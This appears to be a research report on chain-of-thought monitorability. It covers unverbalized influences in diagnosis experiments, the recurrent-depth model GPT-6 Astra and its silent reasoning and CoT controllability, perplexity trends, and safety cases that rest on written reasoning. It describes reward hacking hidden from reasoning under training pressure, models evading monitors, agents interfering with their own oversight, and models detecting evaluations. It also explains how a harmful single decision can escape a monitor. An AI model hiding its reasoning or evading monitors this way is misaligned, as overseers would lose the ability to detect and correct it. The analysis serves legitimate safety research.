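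| Level | What the model needs its chain of thought for | Example: the influence of a patient's age | Example: cheating on a programming task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make at once | The task is simple, and the model just writes in the results that the tests expect |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then allow for age in a single pass | The model has to reason at length to find that the task is too hard, but can then write in the expected results without planning |
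| 2 | Processing what the monitor is looking for | Age slightly biases the reasoning that leads to the diagnosis | The model considers cheating implicitly while it works on the task |
| 3.m | Spending at least m passes in a row mainly on what the monitor is looking for | The model has to reason about the patient's age itself | The cheating is so complicated that the model has to plan it step by step |

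The "m" stands for a number, so Level 3.50 would require at least 50 consecutive passes. In an ordinary model, that means writing at least 50 tokens, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the tokens reveal what the model is working on.

The thyroid results clearly reach Level 1. To see whether they reach Level 2, the researchers tested whether the model could have added the detail's influence in one pass at the end. They took chains the model had written without the detail, forced an early answer at 20 points in each, and found the earliest point after which the answer stopped changing. Then they put the detail back into the prompt, kept the chain and its stored internal data fixed, and had the model answer at that point.

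If the model could add the detail at the end, doing so should have changed the answer about as much as having the detail all along. The change was only about 7% as large for sex and 14% as large for the thyroxine query, so most of the influence must have acted while the model was writing its chain of thought.

In another version, they kept the words fixed but let the internal data change, and the figures rose only to 8% for sex and 22% for the query. For sex in particular, the influence seems to have worked almost entirely by changing what the model wrote. A monitor would have seen those words but no sign that the patient's sex had affected them.

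The model had already settled on an answer at the point the researchers tested, and text that points firmly to one diagnosis may be hard to overturn with a single added fact. The researchers chose the earliest such point for this reason. Testing at the very start or the very end would have given figures near zero. But some of the gap between 7% and 100% could still come from the model having already settled on its answer.

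Bürger and colleagues suggest three explanations for the omissions but tested none of them. The detail may slightly bias many steps of the reasoning. The model may use it implicitly, for instance by applying different normal ranges to men and women without writing this down. Or the model may reason about it explicitly in its activations and leave that reasoning out of the text.

Other work makes the first explanation plausible. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias, which builds up mostly without appearing in the written reasoning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that in some small models, chains that never mentioned a hint still steered the model step by step towards the hinted answer. The second explanation resembles what Ericsson and Simon described in people, who can't report a step that has become automatic. A doctor who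 has learned both sets of normal ranges may read a result as normal for a man without thinking about his sex.

### Does sustained reasoning give an influence away?

Bürger and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that a chain of thought becomes monitorable at Level 3.m if m is large enough. A model that has to think about the patient's age for hundreds of tokens would have trouble keeping age out of the text. They make exceptions for models that training has pushed to hide their reasoning, models that can closely control what they write, and models whose text is illegible.

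METR's results fit it well, since a model has to spend many steps on a complicated clue to decode it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) provide a harder test in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They had seven models make everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark against the option the model had preferred. When the remark stated its point directly, a monitor detected its influence in only 12% of the cases where the model switched.

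They then split the point into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. For example, one company operates the airline, a second handles its baggage, and the second was fined for withholding overtime pay. They made the chains long enough that the models couldn't connect the facts without writing, which took six links for most models and fifteen for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Detection rose to 51%, so having to reason about the remark helped a great deal. But the monitor still missed about half of the switches, even though it had been told which remark to look for.

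Some of those switches may have been unrelated to the remark, because a model can change its choice by chance. Duzan and Cooper Stickland reduced this problem by using only choices that were stable beforehand. Missing detail in the text doesn't seem to explain the shortfall either. The monitor received only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, yet it detected 76% of Opus's switches and 63% of Sonnet's, compared with 33% for Grok 3 Mini, whose full reasoning it received.

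The fifteen-link chains are also a reason for concern about future models. A task's level depends on the model, so a plan that one model has to write out at length may take its successor a single pass.

### Weak points in the evidence

The score assumes that a detail with a sizeable effect on the answer is a key factor, which a good chain of thought should mention. Bürger and colleagues admit that "key" is vague and that a detail could have such an effect just by tipping close calls. For example, both of the thyroid cases they print state that the patient does not have a query about thyroxine use, which a doctor would be unlikely to give as a reason for a diagnosis. The patient's sex is a more persuasive example of a key factor, because people would want to know if it had affected a medical decision.

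The score also doesn't penalize false alarms. A model that named all 22 details as reasons in every case would score perfectly without helping a monitor learn which details mattered. Bürger and colleagues didn't correct for this because their method can show that a detail mattered but not that it didn't.

All of the tasks were harmless, and the models had no reason to hide anything. A model planning sabotage might have to think about it for much longer than a model has to think about a patient's sex, which might make its reasoning easier to catch. But it might also try to avoid being caught, and the results don't show which of these would matter more.

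The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models have. The experiments took about 5,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, and this expense was the main obstacle to testing larger models. Larger models may mention such influences more often, or they may need to write less about them.

Finally, the results apply to large sets of answers, not to any single one. Bürger and colleagues print the chain that Qwen3-8B wrote for the 61-year-old man, in which it called one of his hormone levels normal and reached the right diagnosis. In a chain written without his sex, it called the same level "a bit low" and got the diagnosis wrong. But it made the same mistake in a chain written without his age, so these chains don't show that his sex made the difference. Each run involves random choices, and removing even an irrelevant sentence can change the text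 that follows. A hospital could use this method to find out whether a patient's sex tends to affect a model's diagnoses, but not whether it affected this man's diagnosis.

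## GPT-6 Astra: less written reasoning in a leading model

The diagnosis experiments used small models. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then one of the most capable models available. In the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier OpenAI models. Astra did worse on OpenAI's standard tests of monitorability, solved much longer problems without writing out its reasoning, and had far more control over what it wrote. It also tends to use fewer reasoning tokens, which leaves a monitor less to read.

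Before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written Korbak et al. (2025), a position paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report this information to the EU's AI Office.

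### Thirty minutes of mathematics

UK AISI made Astra answer mathematics problems immediately and estimated a no-CoT time horizon of about 30 minutes. No model it had tested before exceeded about six minutes. Greenblatt had found that the no-CoT time horizon doubled every nine months on easy competition problems, and at that rate a fivefold rise would take about 21 months.

The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. It also had little time for the test and couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent.

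Only extensive contamination could explain the whole rise. Suppose Astra's true horizon were still six minutes, and its success fell with task length at the slope of 0.6 used in the earlier example. It would then solve about 20% of half-hour problems by reasoning. To get half of them right, it would need to have memorized the answers to about 38% of them. If it had memorized a fifth of the answers, its true horizon would be about 17 minutes, still nearly three times the previous record.

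The separate estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, from a broader set of tasks, also suggests that much of the increase is real, though many of those tasks were public too. Outside researchers can't easily check this, because OpenAI doesn't give the public access to the setting that turns off Astra's reasoning.

### How recurrent depth works

OpenAI has not published Astra's design. According to The Information, it draws at least partly on the work of Geiping and colleagues, who built the looped model Huginn. Huginn produces a token in four stages:

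1. A few opening layers turn the text so far into lists of numbers, as in any transformer.
2. A middle block of layers combines these lists with a second set of numbers, called the state, which starts out random. The result is a new state.
3. The new state goes back into the bottom of the same block, together with the original lists, so that the model keeps the question in view. The block uses the same parameters every time.
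4. After the last loop, a few closing layers turn the state into a score for every possible next token, and the system picks one.

Suppose the model has to follow two links, from A to F and from F to C. An ordinary network may find F only after the layers that could look up where F leads have already run. This apparently happened in the two-hop experiment that Brauer and colleagues describe. A looped network normally sends F back through those layers. If the first loop finds F, the second can use the same layers to find C, and only C needs to appear in the text.

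A 32-layer network that runs all its layers twice is as deep as a 64-layer network and needs about as much computation, but its developer has to store only 32 layers. Monitoring the looped network should be no harder than monitoring the 64-layer one.

A company that has trained a looped model may be able to deepen it later by changing one setting, the number of loops, whereas nobody can add layers to a finished network and expect it to work. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn with 64 loops even though it had rarely used that many in training.

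More loops don't always help, though. Ouro, a later open model, uses four loops, and Loopie, a larger model from July 2026, uses two. Some small looped models become unstable in training when researchers add more loops.

Loops may also leave something for a monitor to read. A model that has learned to stop after a varying number of loops must have a usable token after each one, and a developer could log these tokens. In an informal test on a small version of Ouro, more than 95% of tokens were the same after every loop, and many of the changes only affected phrasing. Such a log shows how the model's guess at the next word changed but not why, and gives a monitor much less information than a written argument would.

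### Control over the written text

No-CoT capability measures how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten, while CoT controllability concerns the reasoning it does write. In March 2026 OpenAI published encouraging results on controllability in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks by pairing questions from existing benchmarks with instructions about the chain of thought. A model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain words likely to come up in solving the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. Controllability, the share of chains that follow the instruction, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 reasoning models. The models usually understood the instruction, and many wrote in their chains that they were breaking it but kept doing so.

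Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce control. One open 7-billion-parameter model lost more than 90% of its score while training on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk for now, but called the test an early warning and began publishing the scores in its system cards.

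Astra's card contained that warning six months later. Among reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both earlier OpenAI models.

The limit on length matters because a longer chain gives a model more chances to break the rule. Suppose every sentence in a fifty-sentence chain must follow it. A model that breaks the rule once in a hundred sentences would complete the chain without a violation about 61% of the time. At once in 28 sentences, the rate would be about 16%, and at once in 13, less than 2%. These rates are close to the three models' scores, so a fairly modest improvement per sentence could explain the large jump.

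Chains of similar length can still come from problems of different difficulty, however. Astra reasons more briefly than its predecessors, so it probably solves harder problems in a thousand tokens than they do. Having fewer sentences to control also helps it in practice. The card therefore probably understates how much more control Astra has than its predecessors on any given problem.

Writing in lowercase is very different from concealing a plan, but OpenAI uses the test as a proxy because it can't easily measure how well a model with bad aims would hide them. Astra also seems better at making its reasoning harder to monitor than at making it easier to monitor, which it failed to do when OpenAI asked. In more direct tests, Astra evaded monitors more often than earlier models did when the monitors read only its reasoning, although OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task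 required.

Other models besides Astra have also shown high controllability. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reported in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, had more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody had noticed when Google released it because the test did not exist yet. Claude models had also scored higher than OpenAI's before Astra. So models can evidently gain this control in more than one way, and recurrent depth may not be why Astra has it.

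### The dispute over the cause

After the first reports about Astra's architecture, Greenblatt wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The amount of looping seemed limited, so Astra would still rely on written reasoning to some extent. Greenblatt mainly feared that OpenAI or its competitors would keep adding loops until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively.

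Pachocki answered within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This relieved some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had said the news would be very bad if true, but now judged the architecture less bad than expected.

Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of open models doubles every three to four years. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so twice its depth would be about what the trend predicts for a 2026 model like Astra, whether or not it is looped.

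But it would be more useful to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-4. Pachocki's statement would be true if Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4, which would make Astra four times as deep as Sol. Even doubling the depth can have a large effect. In Merrill and Sabharwal's design for tracking five cups, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps, and 64 layers are enough for more than 16,000. The gain is that large only when the network can combine steps. If it has to take them one at a time, doubling the depth allows at most about twice as many.

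Pachocki's reply was about the current model, but Greenblatt was mostly worried about later ones, and the low number of loops today doesn't resolve that worry. OpenAI could address it by committing to a limit on depth, and several of its own researchers called for a standard shared by all the leading companies.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published that same month, gives OpenAI's account of the decline. It first gives a reason to trust a chain of thought, which is that OpenAI rewards a model for the results of its reasoning and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself. Training therefore gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad ideas there. The company hid the chains of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users largely to protect the chains from such supervision.

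Pachocki names three changes that have weakened this arrangement. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of these, so the boundary around the reasoning has blurred. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, have made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

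The second item describes the problem more than it explains it. The other two could explain different parts of the change. If supervision of a model's messages also affects its reasoning, it could teach the model to control what it writes there, which would raise controllability. There is no obvious reason this would help the model do mathematics without writing out its steps, but better pretraining could.

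Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run in which training did act on the reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacks, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. Over the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11% to 36%. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same.

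OpenAI denies putting direct pressure of this kind on Astra. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the question there until October, attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to pressure on the chain of thought or changes in architecture. He had found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models, and that across several generations of models, controllability correlated strongly with capability without a chain of thought.

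A model's ability to answer without writing out its reasoning could make the written reasoning easier to control. An odd rule about how to write the chain gets in the way if the model needs every sentence to reach the answer, but the text can take almost any form if the model could have answered without it. Researchers could test this by measuring controllability separately on problems that the model can and can't solve without writing. If Astra's control is much weaker on the problems it can't solve without writing, then much of its high score comes from text that it didn't need.

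### Perplexity

Pachocki's third factor, better pretraining, has a standard measure called perplexity. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it to answer questions or reason at length. Perplexity measures how uncertain the base model is about text it has not seen, and lower is better. To calculate it, researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, reverse the sign and exponentiate the result.

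If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity on those two tokens would be 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. (Developers often give the logarithm of the perplexity, which is the quantity that pretraining works to reduce.)

Getting better at predicting text should help a model answer without written reasoning, because it predicts each token without writing any reasoning first. When a page in the training data contains "983 × 43 =", the base model has a single pass to find the next digit. It has the same limit when it predicts a move in a chess game, the line after a skipped step in a proof, or the culprit's name in a detective story. A model that predicts such passages better has often learned to work out more in one pass. It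 may also just know more facts, which lowers perplexity and helps with many questions but involves no extra reasoning.

OpenAI published its perplexity figures in November 2026 and proposed that companies use them to set shared safety limits. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from training after pretraining and from written reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and perplexity fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

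That history may explain why the forecast in *Think Fast* was too low. Ward and colleagues fitted their trend to models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's base models hardly improved for much of the last part of that period. A forecast based on those years would miss a return to rapid progress in pretraining.

Perplexity is an imperfect measure. It depends on the text used for the test, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to use. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose two models each give a sentence an overall probability of 1 in 65,536. If one divides the sentence into eight tokens and the other into four, their perplexities are 4 and 16, although they predicted it equally well.

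The measure also leaves out everything after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open reasoning models on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Newer models can therefore be much more capable than older ones that predict text equally well. The index doesn't isolate what models can do without written reasoning, so the figure for no-CoT capability could be quite different.

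### What OpenAI found in November

Two months after Astra's release, Pachocki and colleagues published OpenAI's fuller study of why chains of thought become harder to monitor. They followed four influences across a model's development, from pretraining onwards, and looked at how they affected the two proxies that had risen sharply in Astra.

| Influence | Proxy affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity in the base model | No-CoT capability | Raises it |
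| Some changes of architecture | No-CoT capability | Raise it |
| Reinforcement learning | CoT controllability | Can raise it |
| Training on text written by models | CoT controllability | Can raise it |

The perplexity result supports Pachocki's essay and is also the hardest result to act on, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. Even if a developer avoided a risky architecture and did not supervise the written reasoning, its next base model would probably still do more reasoning without writing it out.

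The November study partly supports the critics because it found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning. In September, OpenAI's researchers had played down the role of recurrent depth in Astra's decline. Both can be right if Astra uses few loops, but that depends on the size of the effect in Astra, which the study's general finding doesn't establish.

The study's finding on reinforcement learning differs from OpenAI's March report, in which more of this training went with less control over the chain of thought. The March result came from a small model trained only on mathematics, where it doesn't matter how the chain is written. Models like Astra also learn to talk to people, follow detailed instructions and work with other AI systems. Practice in following instructions about messages could carry over to instructions about reasoning. That would fit both findings and would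 mean that the kind of training matters more than the amount.

It is less clear why text from other models should increase control. Perhaps a model trained on many chains of thought learns to treat them as a genre, with conventions it can follow or change, as it can with a sonnet or a legal contract. Text from other models is hard to avoid because AI systems now write so much of what appears online, and developers also generate it deliberately for training.

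Pachocki and colleagues draw their warning about future models from results on two proxies, no-CoT capability and controllability, and either proxy could mislead. A model that can solve a problem without a chain of thought might still write out its reasoning from habit, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 often did with METR-style hints. Both proxies would also have missed a failure in the thyroid cases, where Qwen3-8B's chain of thought left out the influence of the patient's sex even though the model needed the chain and had no instruction to shape it.

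### The trend without Astra

If better pretraining explains Astra's silent reasoning, Astra should fall on the line relating perplexity to no-CoT capability in other models. It does in OpenAI's analysis, but OpenAI included Astra when fitting the line. Because Astra is near the end of the range, including it could have tilted the line and made Astra look closer to the other models' trend than it is.

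draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, refitted the line without Astra in December. The post agrees with OpenAI that lower perplexity reliably goes with more silent reasoning, and it includes a check on open models. But Astra lies far above the line that the earlier models predict. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, puts the gap at about 6.6 standard deviations on one benchmark, and at about 8 on another for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

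These numbers measure the gap relative to the usual scatter, so they don't show how many extra minutes Astra gained. If the line predicts time horizons and the earlier models typically fell within 10% of it, a gap of 6.6 standard deviations would mean a horizon almost twice as long as predicted. If they typically fell within 30%, the horizon would be more than five times as long as predicted.

The line is also uncertain. Perplexity barely changed across OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so they provide little evidence about its slope, and a small error in the slope leads to a larger error in the prediction when the line is extended to a much better base model. The true relation might also be curved. A gap this large is hard to attribute to chance alone, but part of it could come from extending a straight line beyond the range where anyone had tested it.

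The check on open models is useful because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's figures. According to Barlark, it measured the perplexity of 25 models on an alignment team's private code, documents and Slack messages. The models are unlikely to have seen that text in training, though one team's messages are an unusual sample of language. The tests of Claude models without written reasoning excluded any model that wrote out its reasoning in more than 10% of its attempts. For the remaining models, they counted any attempt with written reasoning as wrong, which would make these models look slightly weaker than they are.

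draganover suspects that looping is responsible for Astra's extra capability. It is a natural suspect, since looping adds the serial steps that silent reasoning needs, and Astra made large gains on chains of lookups and similar tasks. But the refit shows only that perplexity doesn't account for everything. Contamination would also lift Astra above the line. So might some unpublished change in its later training.

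OpenAI could separate these explanations by running Astra with fewer loops, if the model still works that way, and measuring how much worse its silent reasoning gets. Training two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, would take longer but give a clearer answer. Testing on new problems that can't have been in the training data would remove the effect of contamination. Until somebody publishes such results, the most reasonable view is that better pretraining explains part of Astra's rise and that the cause of the rest is unknown.

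Because of that remainder, forecasts of silent reasoning may be too low. According to Barlark, the post estimates that an unreleased OpenAI model could do tasks of about 25 minutes without visible reasoning, with a range of 15 to 50, and that models could reach an hour in 2027. The estimate for this newer model is no higher than UK AISI's figure for Astra. The two figures come from different tests, but the trend has just underestimated one model and may well underestimate the next. The post also argues that silent reasoning could keep growing even if perplexity stopped improving, because other changes can increase it too.

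### A boundary that moves with the model

Astra makes it harder to predict from the task alone whether a model will have to write out its reasoning. The models of 2025 nearly always needed a chain of thought to solve a mathematics problem that takes a strong student half an hour. If UK AISI's estimate is right, Astra solves such problems without one about half the time, even though the number of steps and the load on a person's memory haven't changed.

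The number of serial steps in a task predicts whether a model must write out its reasoning better than the task's difficulty for humans does, but that number has to be compared with how many steps the particular model can do in one pass, which its depth limits. If OpenAI's statement is right, this limit has changed by no more than a factor of two since GPT-4, while the mathematics horizon rose about fivefold between the institute's previous best model and Astra. So, as with the models in *Think Fast*, most of the increase probably came from better use of the available depth, unless Astra's predecessors were much shallower than GPT-4.

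The order in which tasks become possible without written reasoning should therefore vary less between models than the boundary of what each model can do silently. If one task requires following ten links and another requires forty, a model should still learn to do the shorter one silently first, provided that both are equally familiar and neither has a shortcut. Astra must still write something down for a long enough chain of steps that can't be combined, because even a looped network completes a limited number of steps before each token.

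A developer therefore has to repeat its no-CoT tests for every new model and whenever the number of loops changes. It can get some advance notice from perplexity, which it knows before the later stages of training begin. For Astra, however, a prediction based on the earlier models' perplexity would have been much too low.

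## Resting a safety argument on reasoning that must be written

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step that its AI system probably won't cause a catastrophe. Early safety cases were simple because developers could argue that their models weren't capable of causing one. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, published in October 2025, predicted that this argument would soon fail and proposed a replacement based on the reasoning that models write out. OpenAI already depends on this kind of evidence, and Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases.

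The roadmap describes two uses for a chain of thought. A developer can monitor a model at work and stop it if its reasoning turns towards serious harm, which supports the claim that the model would not get the chance to cause a catastrophe. Testers can also read a model's reasoning before release to look for dangerous aims, which supports the claim that it would not try to cause one. People can do much of the reading before release, but once millions of people use a model, only other AI systems can keep up with what it writes.

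In both cases, if a thought doesn't appear in the text, the developer treats that as evidence that the model didn't have it. The roadmap acknowledges that this inference is generally unreliable, because models often leave out what influenced them. It therefore limits the claim to reasoning that a model can't do without writing it out.

### The argument in three premises

For any one harmful act, such as a model copying itself off its developer's servers, the argument needs three premises:

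1. The act takes more reasoning than the model can do without writing.
2. A monitor can read the reasoning that the model has to write.
3. The monitor recognises that reasoning as harmful.

The roadmap treats the last two as a single requirement, but they can fail separately. A monitor might be unable to read the text, or it might read the text easily but fail to recognize its significance.

The argument doesn't require a faithful chain of thought. A model can pad its reasoning with irrelevant remarks, or do harmless calculations silently, and the conclusion still follows. But the argument covers only acts that take a lot of reasoning. If a model could cause a catastrophe with very little reasoning, the developer needs a separate safety case for that act.

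Doubts about the premises also add up. A developer who is 95% sure of each one may be only 85% sure that all three are true.

### How much a model can do unseen

A developer can check the first premise by repeating its usual tests of dangerous capabilities without the chain of thought. The test overestimates what the model can do without written reasoning if the model still reasons in writing elsewhere, such as in its reply to the user. It underestimates that ability if the model had no filler tokens to compute on, had little practice at answering immediately, or did badly on purpose. Underestimating is the dangerous error, because it makes a weak safety case look sound. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for measuring scores without a chain of thought after substantial training on similar tasks, which would at least address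 the lack of practice.

No-CoT time horizons give some idea of the margin a safety case would need. UK AISI first put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 30 minutes of competition mathematics, and 凤凰网科技 reports a December figure of about 40 minutes, compared with at most six for earlier models. But a model still succeeds at about half the tasks at its horizon, and failing at sabotage half the time would not make it safe.

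Suppose the developer wants the chance of success to be below 1%. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, success falls that low only on tasks about 200 times as long as the horizon. For a model with a six-minute horizon, that means tasks of about 20 hours. For Astra, it means about 135 hours, or more than three working weeks. These figures suggest that a model's chance of carrying out a plan can be too high even when the plan would take a person much longer than the model's horizon. They aren't estimates of danger, because the curve is unreliable that far out and sabotage is different from mathematics.

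The margin also shrinks with each new model. In *Think Fast*, the horizon doubled about once a year, so a fourfold margin would last two years. Astra alone raised the horizon from six minutes to 40, which is almost three doublings. A developer that had relied on the earlier trend would have lost its whole margin with that one model.

### Whether the text stays readable

When the roadmap appeared, COCONUT and Huginn were small demonstrations that had not matched the performance of leading models. Less than a year later, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. If OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth is right, the model still has to write out long reasoning. Whether the next model will need to do the same depends on a design decision that outsiders may not hear about.

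An ordinary model's text can also become less readable during reinforcement learning. The roadmap identifies two limits on this drift. Developers usually penalize a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, and a model has to write final answers that people understand, so it can't abandon human language altogether.

OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that this may not be enough to keep it monitorable. Even when training penalizes only bad outputs, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Training also reinforces safe-looking reasoning because it makes a safe-looking answer more likely. The paper describes a remedy for each problem, and together they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

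UK AISI's December tests provide some support for the second premise. Recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

### The short step that stays inside

All three premises can seem to hold while a model still does harm, because a harmful task may consist mostly of innocent work. Suppose a model has to write out twenty steps to reconcile a company's accounts, and one bad judgment about whom to pay makes the result harmful. The model can't do the whole task without writing out its reasoning, so the first premise seems to hold. The text is readable, and the monitor would detect a harmful thought if the text contained one. But the model can make the bad judgment in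 a single forward pass without writing it down, so the text contains only the bookkeeping.

In Bürger and colleagues' terms, the system needs its chain of thought to reach the answer, but does not need it to process what the monitor is looking for. Their thyroid cases show that a model can leave an influence out of its written reasoning without bad intent.

The usual reply is that even a poor monitor would probably catch a long enough plan, because longer plans leave more evidence. If a plan has k incriminating steps, and a monitor has a chance p of catching each one, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 10%, the monitor catches 10% of plans with one such step, 65% of those with ten and 99.5% of those with fifty.

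The formula assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. If a model tends to leave out a certain kind of thought, it will probably leave it out every time. With p at 0.1%, fifty steps give the monitor only a 5% chance. Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiment falls between these cases, since the monitor still missed about half of the switches when models had to reason at length about the remark.

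The reply is therefore convincing when the harm itself takes long planning, as in a cyberattack with many stages, but weak when the harmful part is one decision inside a long and legitimate job. As companies give AI agents more legitimate jobs with high stakes, more of the possible harm will come from such single decisions.

### How well monitors do

The largest test of the third premise is *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes. The researchers built 13 evaluations with 24 environments in all, of three kinds:

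- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that yields only to certain theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use a fact about the result that the researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheated on its tests. The monitor has to predict that fact.

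The main score, g-mean², multiplies the share of misbehaviour cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, even when most cases are misbehaviour and its accuracy would be high.

By this measure, most leading models of late 2025 were fairly easy to monitor. However, monitors did very badly on a test of sycophancy, in which models shift their moral judgments to please the user. This may be because a tendency to please can change a judgment without requiring any extra reasoning steps.

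Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. The researchers also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute ranged over two orders of magnitude, and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way requires extra computation and slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Answers may also take longer. The team trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

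*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), however, found that harder tasks consistently showed lower monitorability. Both results can be right, because more reasoning on the same task may give a monitor more evidence, while a harder task produces reasoning that is harder to follow. A safety case needs monitoring to work on hard tasks, so a developer shouldn't assume that results from easy ones will carry over.

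A monitor with a high score can also raise far more false alarms than real ones. One that correctly classifies 95% of jobs with serious misbehaviour and 95% of jobs without it scores 0.90. If one in every 10,000 jobs involves serious misbehaviour, this monitor will raise about 500 false alarms for each real case. Someone has to review them all, or the developer has to make the monitor less sensitive and miss more real cases.

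The results are also a year old. Astra has since done worse on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests than its predecessors. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs, but warned that much larger runs might be different.

### UK AISI's warnings

For the UK AISI report *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. They also reviewed the research on five sources of information about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its activations, the design of its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless somebody intervenes.

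That forecast was based partly on opinion, but the institute's December measurements support it. Besides the gains in silent reasoning, recent models more often evaded a monitor given only their actions. The institute sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. In the incidents that OpenAI has reported, however, the agents' reasoning stayed readable even when they interfered with their own oversight.

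The tests are also becoming harder to trust. In 96% of the institute's test runs before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which undermines any safety case built on test results.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It also warns that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Developers therefore have reason to keep that reasoning visible while they work on alternatives, which is roughly what *Loss of Oversight* recommends.

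### Disclosing the architecture

Redwood Research's proposal mainly addresses the first premise. Under it, companies would report the opaque serial depth of their models, share their evidence about monitorability, and publish a policy on how they would trade performance against monitorability. The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. A design is easier to abandon at the prototype stage than after a company has built its products on it.

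An outside evaluator could check the reported depths by interviewing employees, without companies having to publish their designs. Employees would also have a way to report false statements. Companies would still give away some intellectual property, because competitors could use even a rough depth to judge whether a new design is worth copying. Redwood Research accepts this loss and argues that the public interest outweighs it.

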